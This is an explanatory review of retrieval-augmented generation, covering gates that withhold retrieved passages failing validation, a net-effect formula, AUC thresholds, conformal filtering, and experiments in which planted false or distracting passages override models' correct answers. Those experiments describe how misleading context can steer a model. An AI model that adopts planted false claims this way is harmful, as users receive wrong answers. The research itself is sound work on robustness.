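# Does withholding retrieved evidence that fails validation keep language models from being misled?

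## Retrieved evidence, internal knowledge and the decision to withhold

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives passages fetched for a question before answering it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI Overviews and Microsoft's Bing Chat among the everyday products that use RAG. The fetched text supplies facts that the model never learned, or that changed after its training ended. But a wrong or irrelevant passage sometimes makes the model answer wrongly when it would otherwise have been right. One remedy is a gate, which checks the passages and withholds those that fail, leaving the model to answer from what it learned in training. However, the gate can also withhold a passage that contains the answer.

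### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system's builders cut their documents into passages (also called chunks, documents or contexts in the literature) and run each one through an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question comes in, the system turns it into a vector too, finds the few passages with the nearest vectors, and gives them to the language model with the question. *TopoIntent* (2026), a paper on designing computer networks, describes this as the standard method. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, built a version that runs on a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory. It represents each passage with 384 numbers, retrieves the three nearest passages, and uses a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write the answer.

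The retriever returns the three passages most similar to the query, even if the index contains nothing useful. No step in the process checks whether a passage contains an answer or whether that answer is correct.

A model that receives retrieved passages already has a good deal of information stored in its weights. In the usual notation, which *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) follows, a model without retrieval draws its answer *y* to a question *x* from the distribution P(*y* | *x*). With a retrieved passage *d*, it draws from P(*y* | *x*, *d*). The weights are the same in both cases, so what the model learned in training still influences its answer when it has a passage. Researchers call this stored information parametric knowledge; a plainer name is internal knowledge. The answer a model gives without retrieved passages is its closed-book answer.

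Researchers must choose how to determine what a model knows. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of code generation, treats the model's reply to the question alone as its internal knowledge. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge*, ask each question ten times. They count it as known if at least seven replies are correct and unknown if none is, and they exclude questions with one to six correct replies. A lucky guess can be counted as knowledge in a single trial, but this rarely happens when seven of ten replies must be correct.

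A retrieved passage can conflict with what a model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this from conflicts between passages and from conflicts within the model's memory, where rephrasing a question changes the answer. When passage and memory conflict, neither consistently prevails. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, cites studies in which models ignored the provided text because it conflicted with what they had learned. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found the reverse, with retrieved text overriding correct internal knowledge.

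Retrieved evidence can override a language model's correct internal knowledge. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, which was asked about an American soap opera: "Who is playing Jason on General Hospital?" Without retrieval, the model correctly answered Steve Burton. It answered incorrectly after receiving a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a different character, Cooper Barrett. A search could easily return that passage because it mentions an actor named Jason and the right show.

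"Correctly" here means matching the answer on file in Natural Questions, the 2019 dataset the question comes from. According to Levinsky (2026), in *General Hospital Comings & Goings*, Burton left the show in 2021, came back in 2024 and signed a new three-year contract in June 2026. The answer on file was therefore out of date when Yoran and colleagues published in 2023, though it is now right again.

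### What can be wrong with a passage

A passage can be irrelevant, as a history of Massachusetts General Hospital would be to the Jason question. It can also be true but about the wrong person, place or time. The Gerhardt passage is accurate but about the wrong actor, and a 2015 article naming Billy Miller, who played Jason from 2014 to 2017, would be accurate but too old. Finally, a passage can be false, such as an invented report that Gerhardt had taken over the role. Many papers call any passage that doesn't help "irrelevant", and Yoran and colleagues use the word for the Gerhardt passage.

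Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, a dataset that mixes such faults within a single question. For Michael Jordan's birth year, one document gives 1963 (the basketball player), another gives 1956 (a professor of the same name), and a third gives 1998, a wrong answer the researchers swapped into a real text. They count both 1963 and 1956 as valid because the question could refer to either man. Whether a passage is about the wrong person therefore depends on the question as much as on the passage.

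Distractors, which are passages that resemble useful evidence but do not support the correct answer, seem to do more harm than plainly irrelevant passages. In *PrismRAG*, Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) create distractors for training by changing names, places or dates in a gold passage, meaning one marked in a dataset as containing evidence needed for the correct answer. They then have a model grade each altered passage for how relevant and confusing it is, and keep only the high scorers. According to *The Distracting Effect* (2025), earlier work found that distracting passages harm answers while random ones do not, although in trials by Yoran and colleagues, random passages also lowered Llama-2-13B's accuracy. *The Distracting Effect* also confirms that the irrelevant passages returned by strong retrievers are more distracting than those returned by weak ones, so better search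 does not remove the problem.

A document can distract a model without contradicting the correct answer. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), which tests fact-checking systems, puts such documents in a separate "non-conflicting" class. The Gerhardt passage fits this class because it is an actor's biography, and nothing in it contradicts the fact that Steve Burton plays Jason. A system that checked only for contradictions would let it through.

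### The gate and its four cases

Validation is any check that decides whether a passage may be used. A gate is a rule that passes evidence to the model if validation succeeds and withholds it otherwise. The fall-back is what the system does after withholding evidence, which is to give the closed-book answer unless a study uses something else. The gate that Yoran and colleagues tried uses an entailment model (also called a natural language inference or NLI model), which classifies whether one text implies another. On the Jason question, a system with such a gate should withhold the Gerhardt passage and answer "Steve Burton".

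A designer who wants a model to answer from its own knowledge after retrieved evidence fails a check evidently has to ask for that, with a fresh prompt that drops both the passages and the instruction to rely on them. Fasolino told a model to answer only from the supplied text and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". When the text was three true but off-topic passages, the model declined in all 147 runs. Given no passages and told to use its own knowledge, it got 83.7% right. The test covered only 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous subjects, and the change of instruction accounts for part of the difference, so the size of the gap will not carry over to other systems.

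A gate that withholds everything retrieved for a question replaces the answer the model would have given with that evidence with the one it gives from internal knowledge alone. The gate's effect depends only on whether each answer would have been right.

| Closed-book answer | Answer with the evidence | Effect of withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | None |
| Right | Wrong | Helps: the system recovers a right answer |
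| Wrong | Right | Harms: the system loses a right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | None on accuracy, though the wrong answer may differ |

The Jason question belongs in the row where the model answers correctly without the evidence but incorrectly with it. Letting a misleading passage through is a false acceptance, while withholding a passage that would have helped, as in the row below, is a false rejection. An oracle makes neither mistake because it is told which passages are good. No real system can match it, but researchers use it as a comparison to show how much a system could gain by selecting passages better.

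Several research groups sort answers this way under other names. *M4-RAG* (Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on questions about images, reports a "correctness retention" rate and a "correction rate". The first is the share of answers right without retrieval that stay right with it, and the second is the share of answers wrong without retrieval that it fixes. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) subdivides the no-effect cases into those where the evidence left the answer unchanged and those where it changed the wording but not the correctness.

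Added text can hurt only where the model was right without it and help only where it was wrong, so the rates of harm and help have different denominators. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions with and without one stored web page. Pages paired with questions at random corrected 11.8% of the answers that were wrong without them and spoiled 14.5% of those that were right. At those rates, a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right alone would lose about 12 correct answers and gain 2, while a model that gets 20 right would lose 3 and gain 9. Withholding these pages would therefore help the stronger model and hurt the weaker one.

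These rates are rough. Both conditions in the experiment also included other, unrelated pages, so the "without" condition was not closed-book. Moving the added page to another position changed the label (helped, hurt or unchanged) in 10% of cases, so the row a question falls in depends partly on the prompt's layout.

### Three neighbours of the gate

Some systems decide whether to search before retrieving anything. *R³AG* (2026), a paper on choosing among retrievers, argues for skipping retrieval when the model's confidence in its internal knowledge is high. Such a system must decide from the question alone. A gate acts after retrieval, so it can also react to words in the passage, such as "Cooper Barrett", but it always requires a search and then a check.

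Reordering passages also differs from withholding them. A reranker sorts the candidates and passes on the highest-ranked few, so the model still receives bad passages when every candidate is bad. In *ECHO* (2026), a memory system for software agents, the ranking score sets only the order in which the system inspects candidates, and a search hit does not count as sufficient evidence. A ranking score can be used to withhold passages if the system rejects everything below a cut-off.

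A system can also abstain, or decline to answer. A gate with a closed-book fall-back still answers, which is how it gets the Jason question right, but when the model cannot answer alone, the fall-back produces a guess. Whether a guess is worse than abstaining depends on the scoring. Plain accuracy treats a refusal and a wrong answer alike, whereas Kachuee and colleagues subtract the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, so a wrong answer lowers the score and a refusal does not. Kim and colleagues want a model to abstain only when neither it nor the passage has the answer. Models are poor at recognising that situation. When allowed to abstain and given an uninformative passage, Llama 3 70B declined 43.3% of the questions it could answer on its own.

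### What a validator can check

A validator may test a passage for relevance (is it on the question's topic?), for support (does it imply an answer?) or for truth (is what it states correct?). The results for five passages on the Jason question differ from test to test. Three of these passages (the hospital history, the 2015 article and the report about Gerhardt) are made up for illustration.

| Passage | Relevant | Supports an answer | True |
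|---|---|---|---|
| History of Massachusetts General Hospital | No | No | Yes |
| Gerhardt is known for playing Cooper Barrett | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2015 article on Billy Miller as Jason | Yes | Yes: Miller | Yes, in 2015 |
| Report that Gerhardt now plays Jason | Yes | Yes: Gerhardt | No |
| Levinsky on Burton's new contract | Yes | Yes: Burton | Yes |

A gate that tests only relevance lets through the passage that misled Llama-2-13B. A test of support stops that passage but admits both the outdated article and the invented report, because it doesn't check whether the evidence is true. The verifier in *BELIEFRAG* (2026), for example, prompts a language model to judge only the evidence shown, without outside knowledge, and to score from 0 to 1 how far that evidence entails the draft answer. A false passage that clearly supports the answer can therefore score 1. The verifier also scores contradictions,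 but it can find one only if another passage or the draft answer disagrees with the false passage.

To test whether a passage is true, a system has to compare it with something, such as other passages or a trusted reference. The model's internal knowledge is the easiest to use, but it is risky because people add retrieval largely for facts that the model has wrong or out of date. A model whose training ended in 2022, after Burton had left the show, might well reject a 2024 report that he had returned.

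A passage that fails a check can still be useful. A multi-hop question needs facts from two or more passages, as in an example from Yoran and colleagues: "Where was the place of death of Isabella Of Bourbon's father?" A passage that only identifies the father doesn't support an answer by itself, but the passage about his death may be useless without it.

A gate needs to predict which row of the four-case table a passage belongs to, and relevance, support and truth are all stand-ins for that. Yang and colleagues warn that even a page containing the answer may not help the model reading it, and they test whether it does by running the model twice and comparing both answers with the correct one. A system in live use has no correct answer to compare with, so it scores each passage and withholds those that fall below a threshold. The usual measure of such a score is its AUC, the chance that it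 ranks a randomly chosen good passage above a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and only a score that ranks passages better can reduce both.

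## Theory: when a gate raises accuracy and when it lowers it

A gate raises accuracy if it recovers more right answers by withholding bad evidence than it loses by withholding good evidence. A gate can therefore judge most evidence correctly and still lower accuracy.

### The net effect of a gate

Suppose each question comes with evidence that is either good or bad, and the gate shows the model all of it or none of it. Seven quantities then determine the gate's effect on accuracy. The values below are invented for illustration.

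| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of questions with good evidence | 0.70 |
| r | Share of good evidence that the gate keeps | varies |
| s | Share of bad evidence that the gate withholds | 0.80 |
| Ag | Accuracy when the model sees good evidence | 0.80 |
| Cg | Closed-book accuracy on those same questions | 0.40 |
| Ab | Accuracy when the model sees bad evidence | 0.15 |
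| Cb | Closed-book accuracy on those same questions | 0.35 |

Without a gate, accuracy is p·Ag + (1 − p)·Ab, which comes to 60.5% here. With a gate, the model answers closed-book whenever the gate withholds, so accuracy becomes

p·[r·Ag + (1 − r)·Cg] + (1 − p)·[s·Cb + (1 − s)·Ab].

Subtracting the accuracy without a gate leaves the net effect:

**gain = (1 − p)·s·(Cb − Ab) − p·(1 − r)·(Ag − Cg)**

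The part before the minus sign is what the gate recovers from bad evidence, here 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.20, or 4.8 percentage points. The part after it is the cost of false rejections, which comes to 2.8 points for every tenth of the good evidence that the gate throws away. A gate that keeps 90% of the good evidence therefore gains 2.0 points. One that keeps 70% loses 3.6. Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even rate,

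r = 1 − (1 − p)·s·(Cb − Ab) / [p·(Ag − Cg)],

which is about 0.83.

In this example, a gate that withholds 80% of the bad evidence and keeps 80% of the good makes the system slightly less accurate, because good evidence is more common than bad and helps by 40 points, while bad evidence hurts by 20. To break even, the gate has to withhold bad evidence at 4.7 times the rate at which it withholds good evidence. A perfect gate, which withholds all of the bad evidence and none of the good, would raise accuracy by only 6 points.

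*A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) applies the same kind of subtraction to each token, the word or word fragment that a model predicts next. It treats the effect of retrieved text on that token as a benefit minus a detriment.

### Better models and better retrievers

When a model can answer more questions correctly without retrieval, good evidence raises its accuracy less and bad evidence lowers it more, so both halves of the formula change in the gate's favour. A better retriever makes the gate less useful, because it supplies good evidence more often and so leaves the gate fewer bad passages to catch and more good ones to reject. The table shows the invented example with each of these changes, with s still at 0.80.

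| Change to the example | Break-even r | Gain at r = 0.9 | Gain at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | +2.0 points | −3.6 points |
| Model knows more (Cg = 0.60, Cb = 0.55) | 0.31 | +8.2 | +5.4 |
| Model knows more and resists bad evidence better (also Ab = 0.35) | 0.66 | +3.4 | +0.6 |
| Better retriever (p = 0.90) | 0.96 | −2.0 | −9.2 |
| Better retriever with more distracting errors (also Ab = 0.05) | 0.93 | −1.2 | −8.4 |

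The same gate that raised accuracy by 2.0 points with the old retriever lowers it by 2.0 points with the new one. Builders should therefore retest the gate when they upgrade the retriever.

The benefit from a stronger model is less certain than it appears in the table, because a stronger model may also make better use of good evidence. That would raise Ag, so each false rejection would reduce accuracy more. Kumar (2026) found in *Verification Without Sufficiency* that, on questions that need several passages, a gate's penalty grew as the answering models became more capable.

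### Where the averages mislead

The formula can be inaccurate because it multiplies averages. It subtracts the average benefit of good evidence, Ag − Cg, for every false rejection, but a gate does not reject passages at random. It may tend to reject passages on obscure subjects that are worded unlike the question, and the model is plausibly least able to answer those questions alone. Suppose that on the wrongly rejected questions the model would score 0.70 with the evidence and 0.10 without it. False rejections then lower accuracy on those questions by 60 points instead of 40, and the gain at r = 0.9 shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.6. If instead the questions are so hard that the evidence would barely have helped, the gate does better than the formula predicts.

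The same problem affects the bad evidence. A passage on an unrelated subject is easy to catch but may do little damage, while the Gerhardt passage from the soap-opera question does a lot of damage and is hard to catch. If withholding the bad evidence the gate catches recovers an average of 10 points instead of 20, a gate with r = 0.9 and s = 0.8 loses 0.4 points. To calculate the gate's effect exactly, a researcher has to compare accuracy with and without evidence on the questions where the gate withheld it, rather than on all questions.

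"Bad" evidence may not be harmful. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models often answer correctly when the retrieved text doesn't contain enough information to settle the question, even on questions they can't answer closed-book. Closed-book accuracy on those questions is zero by definition, so a gate that withholds the insufficient text can only lose right answers. If a gate's definition of bad evidence includes enough such passages, Cb − Ab becomes negative, and withholding more of them lowers accuracy further.

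### Thresholds and AUC

As *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) points out, once a gate's score is fixed, only the threshold can be adjusted, so raising s lowers r. Plotting r against 1 − s for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUC is the area under that curve.

At any threshold, r × s cannot exceed the score's AUC, which is the probability that a randomly drawn good passage scores higher than a randomly drawn bad one. The good passage scores above the threshold with probability r, and the bad one scores below it with probability s. Both happen with probability r × s, and the good passage then has the higher score. AUC also counts pairs where the good passage scores higher but both are on the same side of the threshold, so it is at least r × s. For example, a gate with r = 0.9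 and s = 0.8 needs a score with an AUC of at least 0.72.

The AUC a gate actually needs is usually higher. If a higher score always means better odds that the passage is good, then the average of r and s cannot exceed AUC either, and the same gate needs an AUC of at least 0.85. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) proves that AUC minus one half equals the average of r + s − 1 over all thresholds, weighted by how many scores lie near each one. The quantity r + s − 1, called the Youden index, is 0 for a gate that withholds at random and 1 for a perfect gate. A score with an AUC of 0.6 has an average Youden index of only 0.1.

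Sameni also works through the textbook case in which the scores of good items and bad items each follow a bell curve. The results below assume that the curves have equal width and use the accuracies from the invented example.

| AUC | Good evidence kept when the gate withholds 80% of the bad | Gain at that threshold | Gain at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 46% | −10.3 points | +0.1 points |
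| 0.80 | 64% | −5.4 | +0.6 |
| 0.90 | 83% | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| 0.95 | 93% | +2.9 | +3.2 |

At an AUC of 0.80, the best threshold withholds only 24% of the bad evidence, because anything stricter rejects too much of the good. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, cites a common rule of thumb that a single cut-off becomes usable at an AUC of 0.80. In this example, the cut-off would be usable but hardly worth adding. The AUC of real scores varies widely. Kumar measured 0.93 for an entailment score on questions that one passage can answer, and between 0.52 and 0.64 on questions that need several.

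The gate's threshold can be set with a standard medical rule for deciding whom to treat. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) recommends treating a patient if the probability of disease exceeds L/(L + P), where P is the profit from treating someone who has the disease and L is the loss from treating someone who doesn't. For a gate, "treating" means showing the evidence. The profit is Ag − Cg, or 0.40 in the example, and the loss is Cb − Ab, or 0.20, so the gate should show any evidence with more than a one-in-three chance of being good, even if it is probably bad. The rule requires an actual probability, and a raw score of 0.4 may not mean a 40% chance.

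People often choose the threshold with the highest Youden index. According to *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, this assumes a relative weight for the two errors that may not match the decision-maker's. With an AUC of 0.80 and the bell curves above, the Youden threshold keeps 72% of the good evidence and withholds 72% of the bad, but it lowers accuracy by 3.4 points, while the best threshold raises it by 0.6. Rousson and Zumbrunn found a similar problem in medicine, using data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study. They fixed a model's cut-off at the point with the highest Youden index, about 0.31. As a doctor's preferred threshold moved away from that value, the model quickly became worse than treating everybody or treating nobody. For a retrieval system, treating everybody corresponds to having no gate.

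### A gate that weighs each query

A single threshold on passage quality ignores how much the model knows about the particular question. Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, derive a gate that accounts for both. To do this, they replace the RAG system with a much simpler one that can be analyzed mathematically.

In their model, a query is a point in space and its answer is one of a fixed list of labels. A frozen predictor, which stands in for the language model, gives each label a probability. The retriever finds the k labelled examples in its memory that are nearest to the query (the k nearest neighbours, or "k-NN") and gives each label a probability equal to its share among them. If 24 of 30 neighbours carry the label "A", the retriever gives A a probability of 0.8. The main analysis assumes that the memory and the queries come from the same distribution.

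The gate λ sets the mixture of the two predictions. At λ = 0 the system uses only the predictor, and at λ = 1 only the retriever. Biau and Boyer add a retrieval-trust weight, which measures how close the neighbours are to the query:

w = average over the k neighbours of exp(−distance²).

It is close to 1 when the neighbours are near and falls towards 0 as they get further away. For a gate that must choose either 0 or 1, the best choice for each query is to use retrieval exactly when

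retrieval loss + ζ·(1 − w) < model loss.

Each loss is a cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the true label), so a confident wrong prediction has a high loss. ζ (zeta) sets how heavily the gate penalises distant neighbours. Suppose the right label is certain, the model gives it a probability of 0.5 and the neighbours give it 0.8. The loss is then 0.69 for the model and 0.22 for the neighbours. With ζ = 1, the gate uses retrieval if w is above 0.53, which for equally distant neighbours means a distance below about 0.8. If the model had also given the right label 0.8, the gate would not have used retrieval, however close the neighbours were.

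This rule makes the comparison in the net-effect formula separately for each query, which avoids the problem with averages. Calculating either loss exactly requires the true probabilities of the answers, which a working system doesn't have, so a gate should approximate the rule.

Biau and Boyer tested the gate on artificial data and on images of handwritten digits. The artificial data had three labels and 2,000 stored points in a square, with a predictor made to be correct in one band of the square, wrong in another and overconfident in a third. The gate never used retrieval where the predictor was correct. It switched to retrieval where the predictor was wrong and kept using it for some distance outside the square, until the distance penalty returned it to the predictor. It also chose retrieval in the overconfident band, which improved the overall fit but put less probability on the label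 that the neighbours favoured.

The digits experiment used 1,797 images. A simple classifier (logistic regression), trained with 30% of its labels replaced at random, stood in for the language model, and the memory held the correct labels. Accuracy was 93.3% for the classifier alone, 94.4% for retrieval alone and 95.4% for the gated system. Adding noise to the test images lowered all three accuracies, but the gated system was still the most accurate. At one noise level it scored 44%, against 39% for retrieval alone and 32% for the classifier alone. As the noise rose, the average trust weight fell from 0.83 to 0.26, and the gate relied on the classifier more often.

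These experiments confirm that the rule behaves as the mathematics predicts. They provide little evidence of how large the gain would be in a real RAG system, since they involve no language model or text, and the memory was designed to be more reliable than the predictor. Biau and Boyer also acknowledge that the trust weight is limited because it depends only on distance. If the memory holds wrong labels close to the query, as it would with a false news report about the right actor and the right show, w stays near 1 and the penalty does nothing.

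### Conformal filtering

In conformal filtering, the builder chooses the share of good evidence to keep, r, and finds the threshold that achieves it, rather than looking for the threshold with the best net effect. The value of s then depends on how well the score separates good evidence from bad.

Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, a study from Johns Hopkins University, apply the method to snippets of about 500 characters. It works as follows:

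1. Collect a calibration set of questions and retrieved snippets, with a label for each snippet that marks it as relevant or not.
2. Score every snippet, with lower scores meaning more relevant.
3. Take the scores of the relevant snippets only, and sort them from lowest to highest.
4. Choose an acceptable rate of false rejection, α. With n relevant snippets, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
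5. For new questions, keep each snippet whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 relevant snippets and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If a new relevant snippet comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the threshold. This holds even if the score is not a probability or is a poor measure of relevance. However, a gate with a poor score keeps 90% of the relevant snippets only by letting through nearly everything else too. In the invented example, a gate with r = 0.9 has to withhold at least 47% of the bad evidence before it improves accuracy, and the conformal guarantee doesn't cover how much bad evidence the gate withholds.

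Chakraborty and colleagues tried two scores, one based on embedding similarity and one on GPT-4o's relevance ratings. They used two document collections, NeuCLIR and RAGTIME, with different topics for calibration and testing. Both filters met or slightly exceeded their targets, which ranged from keeping 60% of relevant snippets to keeping 95%. The researchers report that filtering cut the retrieved text by a factor of two to three. They measured answer quality only on NeuCLIR, using ARGUE F1, which compares an answer with key facts that people listed. Without filtering, the score was 0.69.

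| Target share of relevant snippets kept | Embedding filter: F1, text removed | GPT-4o filter: F1, text removed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.72, 22% | 0.71, 47% |
| 90% | 0.70, 35% | 0.70, 58% |
| 80% | 0.68, 53% | 0.68, 58% |

The improvements at 95% and 90% are statistically significant but small, and the scores at 80% are indistinguishable from those without filtering. The largest improvement came with the smallest cut in text, which was well under half. For most of these settings, the practical benefit is a shorter prompt with no loss of quality.

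The filter also differs from the gate in the formula, because a model that loses some snippets still has the others and doesn't fall back on a closed-book answer. Llama 3.3 70B supplied the relevance labels, and a tenth of them were checked by hand. The filter is therefore guaranteed to keep 90% of the snippets Llama would label relevant, whether or not they are true.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over all relevant snippets, so some questions may lose far more than 10% of theirs. Chakraborty and colleagues found that an uncalibrated similarity threshold of 0.50 kept 76% of relevant snippets on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between questions. The embedding filter also applies a single similarity threshold to every question, so although calibration chooses a better threshold, there is no reason to expect it to remove this variation.

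### When real questions differ from the calibration set

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new relevant snippet with any of the calibration snippets would not change the odds. If builders calibrate a filter on encyclopaedia questions and users then ask about drug abbreviations, relevant snippets may score systematically worse, in which case more than 10% of them will miss the threshold.

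*C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, shows that the guaranteed share falls by at most the total variation distance between the calibration data and the new data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. With a distance of 0.2, a 90% target guarantees only about 70%. In the paper's tests, actual coverage stayed above the guaranteed level, even under a severe change of subject. A builder can rarely use this bound to set a threshold, because that requires knowing how far future questions will differ from past ones.

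*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the problem, though it studies a related method that filters the claims in a finished answer rather than the retrieved passages. The system splits an answer into single claims, scores each one and deletes those below a threshold. Calibration sets the threshold so that, in a chosen share of answers, every remaining claim is true. When the researchers calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and tested on claims from smaller open models, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, most of all in mathematics. When they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, that share dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data raised it again, but also made the threshold stricter, which left many more answers empty.

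These failures only partly apply to passage filters. Chen and colleagues' method guarantees a limit on false acceptances, and that guarantee fails when there are many convincing falsehoods. A passage filter instead guarantees a limit on false rejections, using a threshold set from relevant passages alone. Extra distractors get through the filter but don't affect this guarantee. It fails when the scores of relevant passages change, as with the drug abbreviations.

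Each guarantee can also be met in a useless way. A passage filter satisfies its guarantee if it withholds nothing, and a claim filter does if it deletes everything, since an empty answer contains no false claims. Stricter targets make a claim filter delete more. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied claim filtering to systems in which GPT-6 Luna or Llama 3.1 8B decided when to search again. At a 95% target, only 17% to 60% of answers had any content left, depending on the model and the dataset. For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, the share of non-empty answers with every claim supported rose from 65% to 89%, but the filter left five in six answers empty. These percentages are rough because each configuration had only 60 questions, half of them used for calibration.

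## Controlled experiments on models given misleading passages

Withholding retrieved text can raise accuracy only on questions that a model answers correctly without the text and wrongly with it. To find out how common this is, researchers put incorrect text in the prompt and count how often the model's answer changes. The results range from almost never to almost always, depending on how the text is written, what other text appears with it, and the instructions in the prompt for using it.

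### Why the early experiments disagreed

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages containing the correct answer to a question and replaced that answer with another name, usually of the same kind. They gave the edited passages to versions of Google's T5 language model that they had trained to answer questions from a passage. In one passage, they changed the country on which the United States declared war in April 1917 from Germany to Taiwan. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

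The researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unedited passage. A model trained on Natural Questions kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news stories, up to 75%. Much of this came from memorising training questions, which larger models did more. Among replies that gave either the original or the swapped answer, the Natural Questions model gave the original 29.5% of the time on questions from its training set, but only 1.5% of the time on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training.

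Longpre and colleagues considered it a fault for a model to ignore its passages, because the model then can't take in new facts. But the same behavior would protect a system that sometimes retrieves false passages.

Two years later, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found nearly the opposite. The researchers had each of eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, answer questions without passages and explain its answers. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. The researchers kept a passage only if an entailment model judged that it supported the answer it was written for, and they dropped questions on which the model changed its answer when shown its own explanation. On PopQA, a dataset of questions about people, places and creative works, they gave each model two passages that opposed its answer and nothing else. GPT-4 kept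 its own answer 8.9% of the time and ChatGPT 3.7%. Google's PaLM2 kept its answer most often, at 15.8%.

The same models kept their original answers much more often when Xie and colleagues gave them passages with swapped words. In one example, the passage was "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. When only a name is swapped, the rest of the passage still points to the original answer, whereas a passage written from scratch has no such clues. The quality of the false text therefore explains much of the disagreement, although the T5 models were also smaller and trained differently.

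Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, directly varied the plausibility of the passages. They showed GPT-5.2 a passage but told it to answer from its own knowledge. It gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it with a far-fetched claim, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. One far-fetched passage claimed that a dance party carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. The plausible passages came from datasets in which a question has more than one defensible answer, so GPT-5.2 may sometimes have changed its answer because of a good argument rather than because it was misled.

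Similar caution applies to Xie and colleagues' figures because they count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Without passages, ChatGPT got 44.4% of the PopQA questions wrong.

When Xie and colleagues put a passage supporting the model's answer beside the opposing one, the models kept their own answers far more often. GPT-4 did so 61.9% of the time, and about 80% of the time for the most popular subjects. The order of the two passages hardly affected GPT-4 but strongly affected some others. PaLM2 kept its own answer 38.6% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72.2% when it came last. ChatGPT slightly favoured whichever passage came first.

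### A single false sentence

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five newer models on 450 PopQA questions, many of them about who directed or wrote something. The study divided the questions into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each misleading passage was a single sentence, placed before the question, that flatly stated a wrong answer.

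In a second version, the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. In a third version, run on 100 of the questions, the model was told that the document might contain errors and to use its own knowledge instead.

| Model | Right without the sentence | Followed the false sentence | Followed it after answering first | Followed it when told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
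| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

Jeripity Venkata did not restrict the questions to facts the models knew, so many of these switches did not replace a right answer. This matters little for Claude and GPT-5.5. Claude followed the false sentence on all but 4 of the 450 questions. It could answer 234 of the 450 without the sentence, so it must have given up a right answer on at least 230. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives at least 272 of 279. A gate that caught these sentences could have recovered nearly every answer the two models got right on their own.

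Most of the models were less likely to follow the false sentence when they had answered the question first. A system could get this protection without a gate by asking for a closed-book answer and leaving it in the conversation when it adds the passages. However, it is uncertain how much of the effect comes from the earlier answer, because the later message also began with a statement that a new source disagreed. Telling GPT-5.5 "You said" followed by its answer, within a single message, had almost no effect, and it still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. Part of DeepSeek's large drop is due to hedging, since a quarter of its replies gave neither answer.

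Once the models had answered, they were less likely to follow a false sentence about a well-known subject than about an obscure one. Claude followed the false sentence on 95.3% of the questions about the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% of those about the most-viewed. Llama did so on 84.6% and 53.8%, while Gemini's rate hardly varied. When the sentence appeared on its own, only Llama showed a clear difference, and some of the claims it resisted were absurd, such as one naming an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

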